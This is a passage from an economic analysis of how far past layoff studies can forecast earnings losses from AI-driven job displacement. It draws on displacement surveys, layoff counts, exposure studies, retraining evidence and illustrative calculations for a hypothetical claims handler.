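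The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the layoffs. A copywriter who loses a job because the agency lost its largest client still counts as displaced from an exposed job. The longer search could also have a cause other than AI, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

### The official survey of January 2026

The same survey covers people who lost jobs for any reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people were displaced from 2023 to 2025, including 4.1 million who had held their jobs for less than three years. Except for the first row, the table covers only long-tenured workers.

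| | Jobs lost in 2021–2023 | Jobs lost in 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 6.3 million | 7.4 million |
| Long-tenured displaced workers | 2.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Employer abolished the position or shift | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| Back at work at the time of the survey | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Unemployed | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Out of the labour force | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| Earning at least as much as before, among those who lost full-time jobs and had new ones | About 62% | About 49% |

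More people lost jobs, but about the same share had found work again. The share who had left the labour force didn't rise. Levy Yeyati's model predicts that rapid automation would lead displaced workers to stop looking for work, which would raise that share. Both columns of the table include job losses from 2023, so the table understates any change between the earlier and later years.

Roughly two-thirds of the increase in displacement among long-tenured workers came from abolished positions. This category would include jobs an insurer cut because it automated claims work, but also jobs it cut because it merged two departments. Manufacturing accounts for 215,000 of the 746,000 additional displacements, and much factory work has little exposure to AI.

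The fall from 62 to 49 percent is the most worrying change, but it covers workers from all occupations. Slower wage growth may explain part of it. Pay rose unusually fast in 2021–2023, which made it easier to match an old wage in dollars.

If AI had already made it much harder to return to work, a comparison of occupations might also show the effect. In January 2026, 69.2 percent of people displaced from sales and office jobs were working again, compared with 65.3 percent of those displaced from production and transport jobs. The Bureau considers the rates for the main occupational groups little different from one another. Sales and office jobs include the secretaries and clerks whom Manning and colleagues consider least able to adapt, but also many workers with low exposure, so the overall rate could hide a problem confined to a few occupations. In professional occupations, the share still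 unemployed rose to 20.4 percent, a possible sign of trouble.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers cited AI for 20,992 announced job cuts in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. That brought the total to 142,393 for the year, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, and to 214,218 since 2023. These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, as reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives a total of 54,836 for all of 2025.

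The companies citing AI now include "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies," according to Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons in November, the most on record for the industry and slightly more than in November 2008, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). If these cuts continue, a claims handler like Maria will find it harder to move to another insurer.

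The monthly count is a poor guide to how many people lost jobs that month. It was 142 in December 2025 and about 1,300 in October 2026, so a few large announcements can change it greatly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026) explains that some employers announce a range, or cuts spread over several years, and that Challenger records the announced figure. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Some of those cuts may come through retirements rather than layoffs.

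Totals also vary between sources. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Challenger's figures through October add up to about 193,000.

Either total is small compared with ordinary job loss. At the 2026 rate, employers would blame AI for about 155,000 job cuts a year, while about 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced from 2023 to 2025. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41 percent lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, although more than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high.

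Some of the cuts blamed on AI probably have other causes. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, suggests that some companies are cutting staff because they hired too many people during the pandemic, and others because they want to free up cash to invest in AI. In the second case, AI did lead to the layoff, but the worker's skills may be as valuable to other employers as before, so the earnings loss could be closer to that of an ordinary layoff.

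The count can also be too low. An employer may replace people with AI without announcing it, and the count leaves out jobs that disappear when employers don't fill vacancies. SIEPR cites human resources executives who see more effect from merged roles and avoided hiring than from layoffs.

AI also creates jobs, but often for different people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared the 208,000 cuts with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Those jobs add to total employment but do little for a 50-year-old office clerk who can't do construction work. In April, Goldman Sachs (2026) estimated that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point, after allowing for jobs that AI had helped create.

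### Young workers whom employers didn't hire

The largest measured effect is on people aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP. They followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with.

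Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap has widened from 15 percent in data through July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

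Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers and partly from more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

Layoff data show so little effect of AI partly because they leave out people who were never hired. If forecasters treated the 19 percent gap as displacement, they would apply the wrong average loss to these young people.

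The gap isn't an estimate of AI's effect. It shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may affect graduate work in particular. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

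### Did exposed jobs weaken before ChatGPT?

The main rival explanation is the rise in interest rates. The US central bank began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after rates started rising but before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused the initial fall. AI models also remained very limited for some time after the release.

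Remote work may have contributed too. New staff learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so employers may prefer experienced people for jobs done from home. Meng and Chen, in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI was available.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. But by the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so the later fall wasn't just the end of a pandemic boom. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and high rates don't obviously explain why the decline is concentrated among young workers in occupations where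 AI does the tasks itself.

The timing suggests that both sides are partly right. SIEPR reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other causes, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, by which time AI was more capable and more widely used. Meng and Chen report that a study by Tucker found a 12.4 percent decline among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. AI is therefore a plausible cause of much of the decline since 2024, but a forecaster shouldn't attribute the whole 19 percent to it.

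### How much job loss could the data hide?

Most comparisons of all workers find no clear effect of AI on employment. SIEPR calculates that from 2022 to 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations.

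American workers expect far worse. Those surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average. In a workforce of about 150 million, that would mean 30 million layoffs, four times the number displaced for all reasons from 2023 to 2025. People who used AI at work put their risk at 25 percent, and those who used it for more hours a week were more afraid. They may have seen early what AI can do, but we can't yet use their fears to forecast layoffs.

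A finding of no clear effect can still leave room for a good deal of job loss. Meng and Chen ask how large the effect could be without contradicting the data. Their calculation uses a simple relation:

Percentage fall in employment ≈ q × percentage of work time done with AI

Here q measures how strongly employment responds to AI use. American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Each hour of use therefore saved about 0.36 hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, q would be 0.36.

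Neither of the two main comparisons can rule out that all the time saved by AI was turned into job cuts. The first excludes only values of q above 0.39, while full conversion would give about 0.36. The second excludes only values above 0.45, while full conversion would give 0.35. For example, if claims handlers do 10 percent of their work with AI, full conversion would lower their employment by about 3.6 percent, but the first comparison could rule out only a fall of more than about 3.9 percent.

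Across the whole US workforce, full conversion would remove 2 to 3 million jobs, 10 to 15 times the number of cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. This is the most extreme case, and there is no evidence in the data that it has happened. The limits also depend on several assumptions, including that employment responds equally strongly to AI use in every occupation. But the lack of a clear effect doesn't prove that AI has displaced almost nobody.

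This is compatible with Hartley and colleagues' conclusion that the data rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. Job losses of 20 percent over several years would be obvious in the data, though 2 percent would be hard to detect. These limits apply only to the amount of AI use so far. If workers came to use AI for half their hours, the same q would imply a much larger fall in employment.

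### Does retraining help?

Training seems to help workers from exposed occupations, mostly by moving them into less exposed ones. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied training funded by the main US government programme for job seekers from 2012 to 2024. They compared people who trained with similar people who received only job-search help from the programme.

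For people from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into less exposed work and, to a lesser extent, to their taking more courses in skills that complement AI. The most common exposed occupations among the trainees included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). Maria has more in common with these workers than with the software developers who feature in much of the debate about AI.

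Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily had earnings gains 29 percent smaller than those who took more general training, according to the abstract of the study's first version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). Even so, workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations earned more by moving into more AI-intensive work. An office clerk might therefore do better to train as a care worker than to train to run an automated office, but this depends on the occupation.

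A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, twice what Maria loses each year after she finds a new job. A forecaster can't simply subtract that gain from the loss, because the people who trained may have been more determined than those who only asked for help with their job search. Most of the people studied also trained before generative AI was in wide use, and few of them can have lost their jobs to it.

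The gains also depended on a strong job market. In the first version, the positive returns came from the most recent years, when employers struggled to find staff. The abstract suggests that a training certificate may count for more when employers have to consider people they would normally pass over. If AI displaced many clerks at once, employers would have plenty of applicants, and the return could fall back towards $1,000 a quarter, or lower, just as more people needed the training.

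## What do past losses imply for AI displacement in numbers?

If AI displaced 6.5 percent of workers over ten years, their lost earnings over the two decades after each layoff would probably total about 10 percent of what the whole workforce earns in one year. Other reasonable assumptions give totals from 3 to 18 percent. The total depends more on how many people are displaced than on the exact loss per person, and a 1 percent change in everyone else's pay could outweigh the whole loss.

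### Matching patents to tasks

A forecaster can estimate how a technology changes the earnings of everyone who does a certain kind of work, instead of starting with layoffs. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) did this for the United States from 1981 to 2016. The historical figures here come from its November 2025 revision.

They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, sort written descriptions of each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, and it labelled about 62 percent of the tasks as routine. They then selected breakthrough patents, the 10 percent whose text differed most from earlier patents while resembling later ones, and measured how closely each matched an occupation's tasks. They counted a patent as labour-saving if it resembled routine tasks and as labour-augmenting, meaning it should make workers more productive, if it resembled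 non-routine ones. For example, a patent for processing transactions in medical savings accounts is closest to the routine tasks of insurance claims clerks, who do much the same work as Maria.

An occupation's exposure to labour-saving technology in a given industry and year is

Exposure = θ × log(1 + Σ ρ)

Here θ is the share of the occupation's tasks that are routine, and ρ is the similarity between those tasks and one breakthrough patent. The sum covers all breakthrough patents that firms in the industry received that year. The logarithm keeps a few industries with thousands of patents from dominating the results.

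Kogan and colleagues linked these exposures to Social Security earnings records. They measured how each worker's average earnings changed from the previous three years to the next five, then compared that change across workers of the same age with similar past earnings. The records still cover workers who change employer or occupation, so the estimates include earnings after a layoff.

Workers at the 90th percentile of labour-saving exposure earned about 2 percent less over five years than workers at the median. The loss was similar for manual and office workers, for graduates and non-graduates, and for workers of different ages. Labour-augmenting technology also lowered existing workers' earnings, by about 1.3 percent, even though employment in the affected jobs grew. The best-paid 5 percent of workers in a job lost 4.6 percent, while people new to it earned more. Kogan and colleagues think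 new tools made some of the older experts' skills obsolete.

Greater labour-saving exposure also raised the chance of a damaging job loss by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. People who had such a job loss earned 94 log points less, or roughly 60 percent. Multiplying the added chance by this fall in earnings gives a loss of about 1 percent (0.011 × 94), half of the average loss. The 60 percent figure is high partly by definition, because the study counted a change of employer as a job loss only if the worker's earnings growth was also in the bottom fifth.

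### Applying the model to AI

In slides for an earlier version of the study, Kogan and colleagues used their model to predict how AI would change the earnings of people already in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to classify which tasks AI could do with little human help and which it could only assist with. From these classifications, their earnings model estimated three effects. Automation lowers earnings, complementarity raises them by making workers more productive, and skill loss lowers them because experienced workers have to learn new ways of working.

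| Occupational group | Automation | Complementarity | Skill loss | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | −6.9% | +6.8% | −8.6% | −8.7% |
| Transportation | −5.6% | +5.1% | −6.4% | −6.9% |
| Production | −5.5% | +3.4% | −4.3% | −6.3% |
| Sales | −3.8% | +8.1% | −10.2% | −5.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | −2.0% | +5.8% | −7.3% | −3.5% |
| Healthcare practitioners | −1.2% | +3.5% | −4.3% | −2.1% |
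| All workers | −2.7% | +5.0% | −6.2% | −4.0% |

If everyone's earnings fell by 4.0 percent for five years, the total loss, discounted at 5 percent a year, would be about 18 percent of one year's aggregate earnings. Most of the affected workers would keep their jobs.

The ranking of occupations is more reliable than the size of the losses, because Kogan and colleagues scaled the results by assuming that automation would cost the worst-affected occupation 10 percent over five years. They based this assumption on order clerks, whose wages fell by about 20 percent relative to other clerks after online shopping spread. Doubling the 10 percent would roughly double every number in the table.

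The table also leaves out gains that spread through an industry. In the historical data, a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's innovation raised the earnings of all its workers by about 2.5 percent over five years. If AI had a similar effect, it could offset more than half of the average loss.

The November 2025 revision leaves the AI predictions out of its main text and estimates a smaller skill loss for existing workers, with a parameter of 0.040 instead of 0.052. That change alone would reduce the figures in the skill-loss column by about a quarter. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its judgements probably understate what AI can now do in programming and other professional work. The historical estimates may also fit these occupations less well. Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller point out that earlier technologies mostly affected middle- and low-skilled occupations, while AI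 exposure is concentrated in white-collar ones.

### Exposed workers who gained

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the patent study, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It links a US Census Bureau survey of businesses to tax records and studies firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. Within each firm, it compares the wage growth of workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations with that of their colleagues.

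After a firm adopted AI, exposed workers' wages grew 2 to 3 percent more than other workers' wages. Exposed workers were also no more likely than others to suffer the sharp fall in earnings that Chequer and colleagues used as a sign of a layoff. Of the firms using AI, 83 percent reported no effect on the size of their workforce, about 10 percent said it had grown and 6 percent said it had shrunk.

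Despite the average gain, exposed workers at firms that cut staff suffered serious losses, roughly 6 to 7 percent relative to others.

These firms mostly adopted AI before ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about generative AI. The exposure measure is based on the AI work that people described on their résumés. Health records specialists, mathematicians and economists score near the top, while insurance underwriters score zero. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may miss the effects of modern chatbots, and they plan to repeat the analysis with newer data.

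They also built a model in which firms need data from human workers to train AI. A firm can use AI for part of a worker's job, or dismiss the worker once it has enough data. The model then simulates twenty years of progress:

| Change by 2042 | Unemployment in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Automation becomes 90% cheaper | 4.4% |
| Share of skills that AI can replace rises ninefold | 6.3% |
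| Both | 5.0% |
| AI becomes a perfect substitute for workers' other skills | 5.6% |
| Perfect substitute, and the share of replaceable skills rises ninefold | 14.8% |

In most of these scenarios, unemployment stays low because workers retrain and firms still need them. In the last one, AI no longer makes workers' remaining skills more valuable, and unemployment more than triples. Chequer and colleagues estimated how strongly AI and workers complement each other from the wage gains at firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022. If newer AI replaces workers more easily, the scenarios with low unemployment don't apply.

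Workers could still lose a lot during the transition. In the scenario with a ninefold rise, the retraining rate increases from 17 to 69 percent, and people in the model retrain while unemployed.

### A simple forecast

For people who lose their jobs, the layoff studies allow a more direct calculation:

Total loss, as a share of one year's aggregate earnings = p × L

Here p is the share of workers displaced, and L is the present-value loss per displaced worker in years of earlier pay. The formula assumes that displaced workers earn the average wage. The total would be smaller if AI mostly displaced clerks and larger if it mostly displaced software developers.

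The middle of Goldman Sachs's range for p is 6.5 percent over ten years. Davis and von Wachter estimate L at 1.4 years of pay when unemployment is below 6 percent and 2.8 years when it is above 8 percent. With these values, the total is 9.1 percent of one year's aggregate earnings (0.065 × 1.4) or 18.2 percent (0.065 × 2.8).

In a workforce of 150 million, 6.5 percent is 9.75 million people, or 975,000 a year over ten years. That is about six times the annual rate of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026, and it would add roughly 40 percent to the 2.5 million Americans displaced each year for all reasons.

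The 6.5 percent has to refer to people who lose their jobs, not jobs that disappear. How many people employers displace depends partly on how much of each occupation's work AI takes over. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic switching, which replaced telephone operators, with a tool that only automates academic economists' expense reports.

### Four adjustments

The estimates of 1.4 and 2.8 years are for men who had held their jobs for at least three years and lost them in mass layoffs. A forecast for AI needs to correct for this narrow group and for conditions that were absent in earlier layoffs. The low case starts from 1.4 years, the middle case from the overall average of 1.71 and the high case from 2.8.

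**Short-tenured workers.** About 45 percent of Americans displaced from 2023 to 2025 had held their jobs for at least three years. The others probably lose less, but no study gives a matching twenty-year figure for them. The low case assumes that they lose nothing, the middle case a quarter as much as long-tenured workers, and the high case half as much. For the middle case, the average loss is

1.71 × (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25) = 1.00 years of pay

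Spread evenly over twenty years, the loss is 7.7 percent of pre-layoff pay per year. This falls within the 5 to 10 percent that a broad group of displaced workers probably loses in the tenth year after a layoff.

Davis and von Wachter's comparison group includes workers who later lost their jobs, so the middle and high cases need no correction for later job losses. The low case cuts the loss by a third because displaced workers' pay may have been falling behind before the layoff. A recent method that accounts for this reduced one estimate by about a third.

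**Occupation-wide decline.** The middle case adds a yearly loss of 5 percent of earlier pay for ten years, based on the extra 5-point loss that Goldman Sachs economists found in occupations shrunk by technology. The added loss has a present value of 0.41 years of pay. The high case extends it to twenty years, which raises the present value to 0.65 years of pay. The low case adds nothing, on the assumption that other employers keep hiring for the same work.

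**Crowding.** The queue formula in Levy Yeyati's model roughly estimates how much longer people would wait for new work. If employers displace 0.65 percent of the workforce each year, and employers and training systems can absorb up to 2.6 percent, the average wait is about 0.11 years (nearly six weeks) longer than with no queue. The middle and high cases count this extra wait as lost pay. The low case assumes twice the capacity, which cuts the extra wait to 0.05 years.

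The table shows the loss per displaced worker after each step, in years of pay. The figure in brackets is the total for all displaced workers, as a share of one year's aggregate earnings.

| After this step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.40 (9.1%) | 1.71 (11.1%) | 2.80 (18.2%) |
| Short-tenured workers | 0.63 (4.1%) | 1.00 (6.5%) | 2.03 (13.2%) |
| Comparison group | 0.42 (2.7%) | 1.00 (6.5%) | 2.03 (13.2%) |
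| Occupation-wide decline | 0.42 (2.7%) | 1.41 (9.2%) | 2.68 (17.4%) |
| Crowding | 0.47 (3.1%) | 1.52 (9.9%) | 2.79 (18.1%) |

The middle and high totals are close to the simple forecast's, but only because the adjustments happen to offset each other. In the middle case, including short-tenured workers removes 0.7 years of pay, and the last two steps add back about 0.5. The high case also counts some crowding twice, because its loss of 2.8 years' pay comes from a period when many people were already looking for work.

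If 150 million workers earned an illustrative average of $60,000, losses in the middle case would total about $890 billion, or roughly $91,000 per displaced worker. These totals discount each person's losses only to the date of their own layoff. Discounting all losses to the start of the ten years would make the totals about a fifth smaller.

### If AI displaces 30 percent of workers

If AI displaces 30 percent of workers over ten years, close to the total in Levy Yeyati's model, the first three adjustments stay the same but crowding becomes much worse. Each year, 3 percent of the workforce joins the queue for new work, and at most 2.6 percent can leave it. By the tenth year, almost 8 percent of the workforce is waiting. The extra wait averages about 1.35 years across all displaced workers. With twice the capacity, as in the low case, the average falls to 0.33 years.

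| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per displaced worker before crowding, in years of pay | 0.42 | 1.41 | 2.68 |
| Extra loss from crowding | 0.33 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Loss per displaced worker | 0.75 | 2.76 | 4.03 |
| Total, as a share of one year's aggregate earnings | 22% | 83% | 121% |

In the middle case, less than five times as many workers are displaced as before, but the total loss is more than eight times as high. Increasing the earlier total in proportion to the number of workers displaced would give only about 46 percent.

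The 83 percent figure could easily be too low. The calculation assumes that everyone in the queue eventually finds work, although the model predicts that many would leave the labour force for good. It also uses the same 5 percent penalty for a shrinking occupation, even though displaced workers would have trouble finding an occupation that wasn't shrinking. The figure could be too high if AI makes the economy grow fast enough to create new jobs quickly, which the queue formula doesn't allow for.

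### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values. The middle forecast is a loss of 9.9 percent.

| Input | Range | Total, as a share of one year's aggregate earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of people who keep their jobs | 1% higher to 1% lower, for 20 years | Gain of 2.4% to loss of 22.1% |
| Share of workers displaced | 3.25% to 13% | Loss of 4.7% to 21.7% |
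| Starting loss | 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay | 8.7% to 14.0% |
| Extra loss in a shrinking occupation | None to 5% of pay a year for 20 years | 7.2% to 11.5% |
| Loss of short-tenured workers | None to half that of long-tenured workers | 8.3% to 11.4% |
| Comparison group | Loss cut by a third to no change | 7.7% to 9.9% |
| Crowding | Twice the capacity to all layoffs within three years | 9.5% to 11.5% |

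Among the inputs that concern displaced workers, their number matters most. Halving or doubling Goldman Sachs's figure gives only a modest range. American workers see a 20 percent risk of losing their own jobs to AI within two years. If they are right, three times as many people as in Goldman Sachs's figure would lose their jobs, in a fifth of the time. Better estimates of how many people employers will lay off would narrow the forecast much more than better estimates of the loss per worker.

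The pay of people who keep their jobs matters even more because there are so many of them. If 93.5 percent of workers earned 1 percent less for twenty years, they would lose 12.2 percent of one year's aggregate earnings, more than all displaced workers together would lose. In their slides, Kogan and colleagues predict that existing workers' pay will fall, before any gains from higher productivity, while Chequer and colleagues found higher wage growth for exposed workers at firms that adopted AI early. Since even the direction of this effect is uncertain, the middle forecast is best read as an estimate of displaced workers' losses, not of AI's effect on all workers' earnings.

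A small increase in everyone's pay could make the total look harmless, or even turn it into a gain, but a 1 percent raise for Maria's former colleagues doesn't help her.

The forecast also leaves out people whom employers never hire, so it would be small if AI reduced jobs mainly through unfilled vacancies.

### What it would cost to insure workers

Several current proposals would compensate workers for part of these losses. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, sets out one for people affected by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that governments should act now even though nobody knows how fast or how large the disruption will be. A basic costing needs four numbers:

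Annual cost = people displaced per year × share who qualify × payment per year × years of payment

Take an invented scheme that pays workers half the difference between their old and new pay for three years. Suppose it covers the 975,000 people a year in the forecast, 66 percent of them find work and qualify, and each earns $6,000 a year less than before. The cost settles at

975,000 × 0.66 × $3,000 × 3 = about $5.8 billion a year

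This is less than 0.1 percent of aggregate earnings of $9 trillion. It's cheap mostly because it replaces so little of the loss. Someone like Maria would receive $9,000 in total, about a tenth of her present-value loss of $92,500. People who never found another job would receive nothing, although they lose the most.

The cost also depends on whether officials can tell who lost a job to AI. If the scheme covered all displaced workers, about 3.4 million people a year would enter it instead of 975,000, and the cost would rise to about $20 billion.

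Chequer and colleagues include this problem in their design, which taxes firms' profits and data sales to pay people whom AI has fully replaced. They assume that only 10 percent of those people can prove it and collect. In their model, the best tax rate is 0.74 percent, and each person who qualifies receives about $120,000. That would more than cover Maria's loss, but nine out of ten people in her position would get nothing.

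## When would past layoffs stop being a guide?

Past layoffs stop being a guide once AI leaves displaced workers with few other jobs to move into. Every estimate of earnings losses from past layoffs comes from an economy in which most other work still needed people. If AI replaces only some occupations, a forecaster can adjust the estimates. If it replaces most computer-based work within a few years, the estimates cover only part of the loss. If it can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, they are almost useless.

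The table checks each case against the five conditions for carrying over an old estimate.

| Condition | AI replaces some occupations | AI replaces most computer-based work within a few years | AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people lose their jobs | No, but a forecaster can adjust for age, tenure and pay | No | No |
| Their pay falls for similar reasons | Only partly | No | No |
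| Similar numbers lose jobs at once | Yes | No | No |
| Plenty of other jobs exist | Yes | Mostly physical and in-person jobs | No |
| Displacement happens at a similar speed | Yes, if it takes a decade or more | No | Perhaps, but a slow change wouldn't bring other jobs back |

### When everyone's pay changes

In the regression behind most layoff studies, the time effect removes from the estimated loss any change in pay shared by displaced workers and the comparison group. This is useful when a layoff coincides with a recession. But if AI changes everyone's pay, the time effect removes part of the loss the forecaster wants to measure.

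Suppose both groups earned 100 before AI and would have gone on earning 100 without it.

| What AI does to other workers' pay | Displaced workers now earn | Comparison group now earns | Measured loss | Actual change for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 100 | 25% | −25% |
| Lowers it | 60 | 80 | 25% | −40% |
| Raises it | 105 | 140 | 25% | +5% |

The measured loss is the gap as a share of what the comparison group earns, such as (80 − 60) / 80. It is 25 percent in every row, although displaced workers lose 40 percent of their earlier pay in one row and gain 5 percent in another. Dividing the gap by earlier pay would give a loss of 20 percent in the second row, even further from the actual loss of 40 percent.

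In the last row, AI has made the whole economy more productive. The laid-off workers earn 25 percent less than the 140 they would be earning if they had kept their jobs, but 5 percent more than they would have earned without AI. The loss is the relevant figure for compensating people for layoffs, and the gain for forecasting what AI does to people's incomes.

A forecaster can combine the two effects:

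Actual change = (1 + g)(1 − L) − 1

Here L is the measured loss and g is the change in the comparison group's pay. Layoff studies supply L, but g has to come from a model of the whole economy, and such models give widely different results. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) uses one in which AI can do a task itself, speed it up or make it simple enough for less skilled people. In the scenario with moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent. A displaced worker with a measured loss of 25 percent would then be only 4 percent worse off (1.28 × 0.75 = 0.96).

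That result depends on every worker adopting AI. Althoff and Reichardt estimate adoption costs from current AI use, and these costs are highest for less skilled workers. When they include them, the average wage gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent, and the displaced worker loses almost the full 25 percent.

An estimate of the total loss can be further off than an estimate of the average loss. Suppose 30 of 100 workers are displaced and pay changes as in the second row. Multiplying the 30 displaced workers by the gap of 20 between them and the others gives a loss of 6 percent of the group's old earnings. The true loss is 26 percent, because the displaced workers each lose 40 and the other 70 each lose 20.

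### If AI replaces some occupations

Maria's case doesn't meet the condition that pay falls for the same reason as in past layoffs, because her skills lose value at every insurer. But other occupations are still hiring, so past layoffs remain a reasonable guide to her losses if a forecaster adds about 5 percentage points a year to account for her shrinking occupation.

They say nothing about colleagues whose jobs survive in a different form. If AI takes over the paperwork in claims handling, those who stay will spend more of their day talking to customers. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model what this does to pay. Each occupation combines several tasks, and workers differ in how good they are at each. When a machine takes over one task completely, a worker's pay changes by

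a × (skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

plus a change that is the same for everyone in the occupation. Here a is the share of working time that the automated task used to take, and the model measures skill in logarithms, so a difference of 0.3 is roughly 30 percent.

Suppose paperwork takes 40 percent of a claims handler's time. Maria is average with customers but 0.3 above average at paperwork. Her pay falls by about 12 percent (0.4 × −0.3). A colleague who is average at paperwork and 0.3 above average with customers gains about 12 percent. Both have the same exposure to AI, and neither loses a job.

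To estimate how skills vary, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 types. They used the pay and job changes of Americans in a long-running survey to infer how good people are at each type. For example, someone who earns more as a software engineer than as an economist is probably better at coding than at writing.

Freund and Mann's conclusions about who loses have changed. In the 2025 version, they automated one task, processing and analysing records, and held the prices of each occupation's output fixed. People who left exposed occupations lost, while those who stayed gained. In a revision presented in June 2026, they let prices adjust and automated part of every task that language models can do. Moderate exposure now raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it, but the largest gains and the largest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations.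 Many of those who lose are trapped, because the automation also lowers what they could earn in the occupations they would most likely move to.

The revised result is the better guide because it covers a broader range of AI's abilities. But everyone in the model always has work, so the model can't show how many of the trapped workers would eventually lose their jobs. It also assumes that people's skills never change, so it probably overstates the losses of workers who could learn new ones.

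Trapped workers would also distort layoff studies. Researchers would put them in the comparison group, and their falling pay would make the displaced workers' losses look smaller.

### People who never get hired

Young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation have no previous earnings to measure a loss against, so studies of graduating in a recession are a better guide for them than studies of layoffs. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) linked Canadian university records to earnings records and compared men who left college in good and bad years. When unemployment was about 5 percentage points higher, graduates at first earned about 9 percent less. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten.

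For a graduate who would otherwise earn $50,000 a year, a loss that shrinks steadily from 9 percent to zero over ten years adds up to about half a year's pay. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the loss is roughly $21,500, less than a quarter of Maria's. A forecaster who assumed that every unhired graduate loses as much as the average displaced worker would greatly overstate the total.

The Canadian graduates recovered mainly by moving from low-paying employers to better ones, and the least advantaged sometimes never caught up. Such moves depend on better employers hiring again, as they do when a recession ends. If AI permanently closes the junior jobs where accountants or programmers learn their trade, the earnings loss could last much longer than ten years. The loss could also be smaller if young people choose other occupations early enough, as young American women did after telephone companies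 automated their switchboards.

The weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations since 2022 is some evidence that this loss is real. A forecast should list it separately, with its own estimates of the number of people affected and their average loss.

### If AI replaces most computer-based work within a few years

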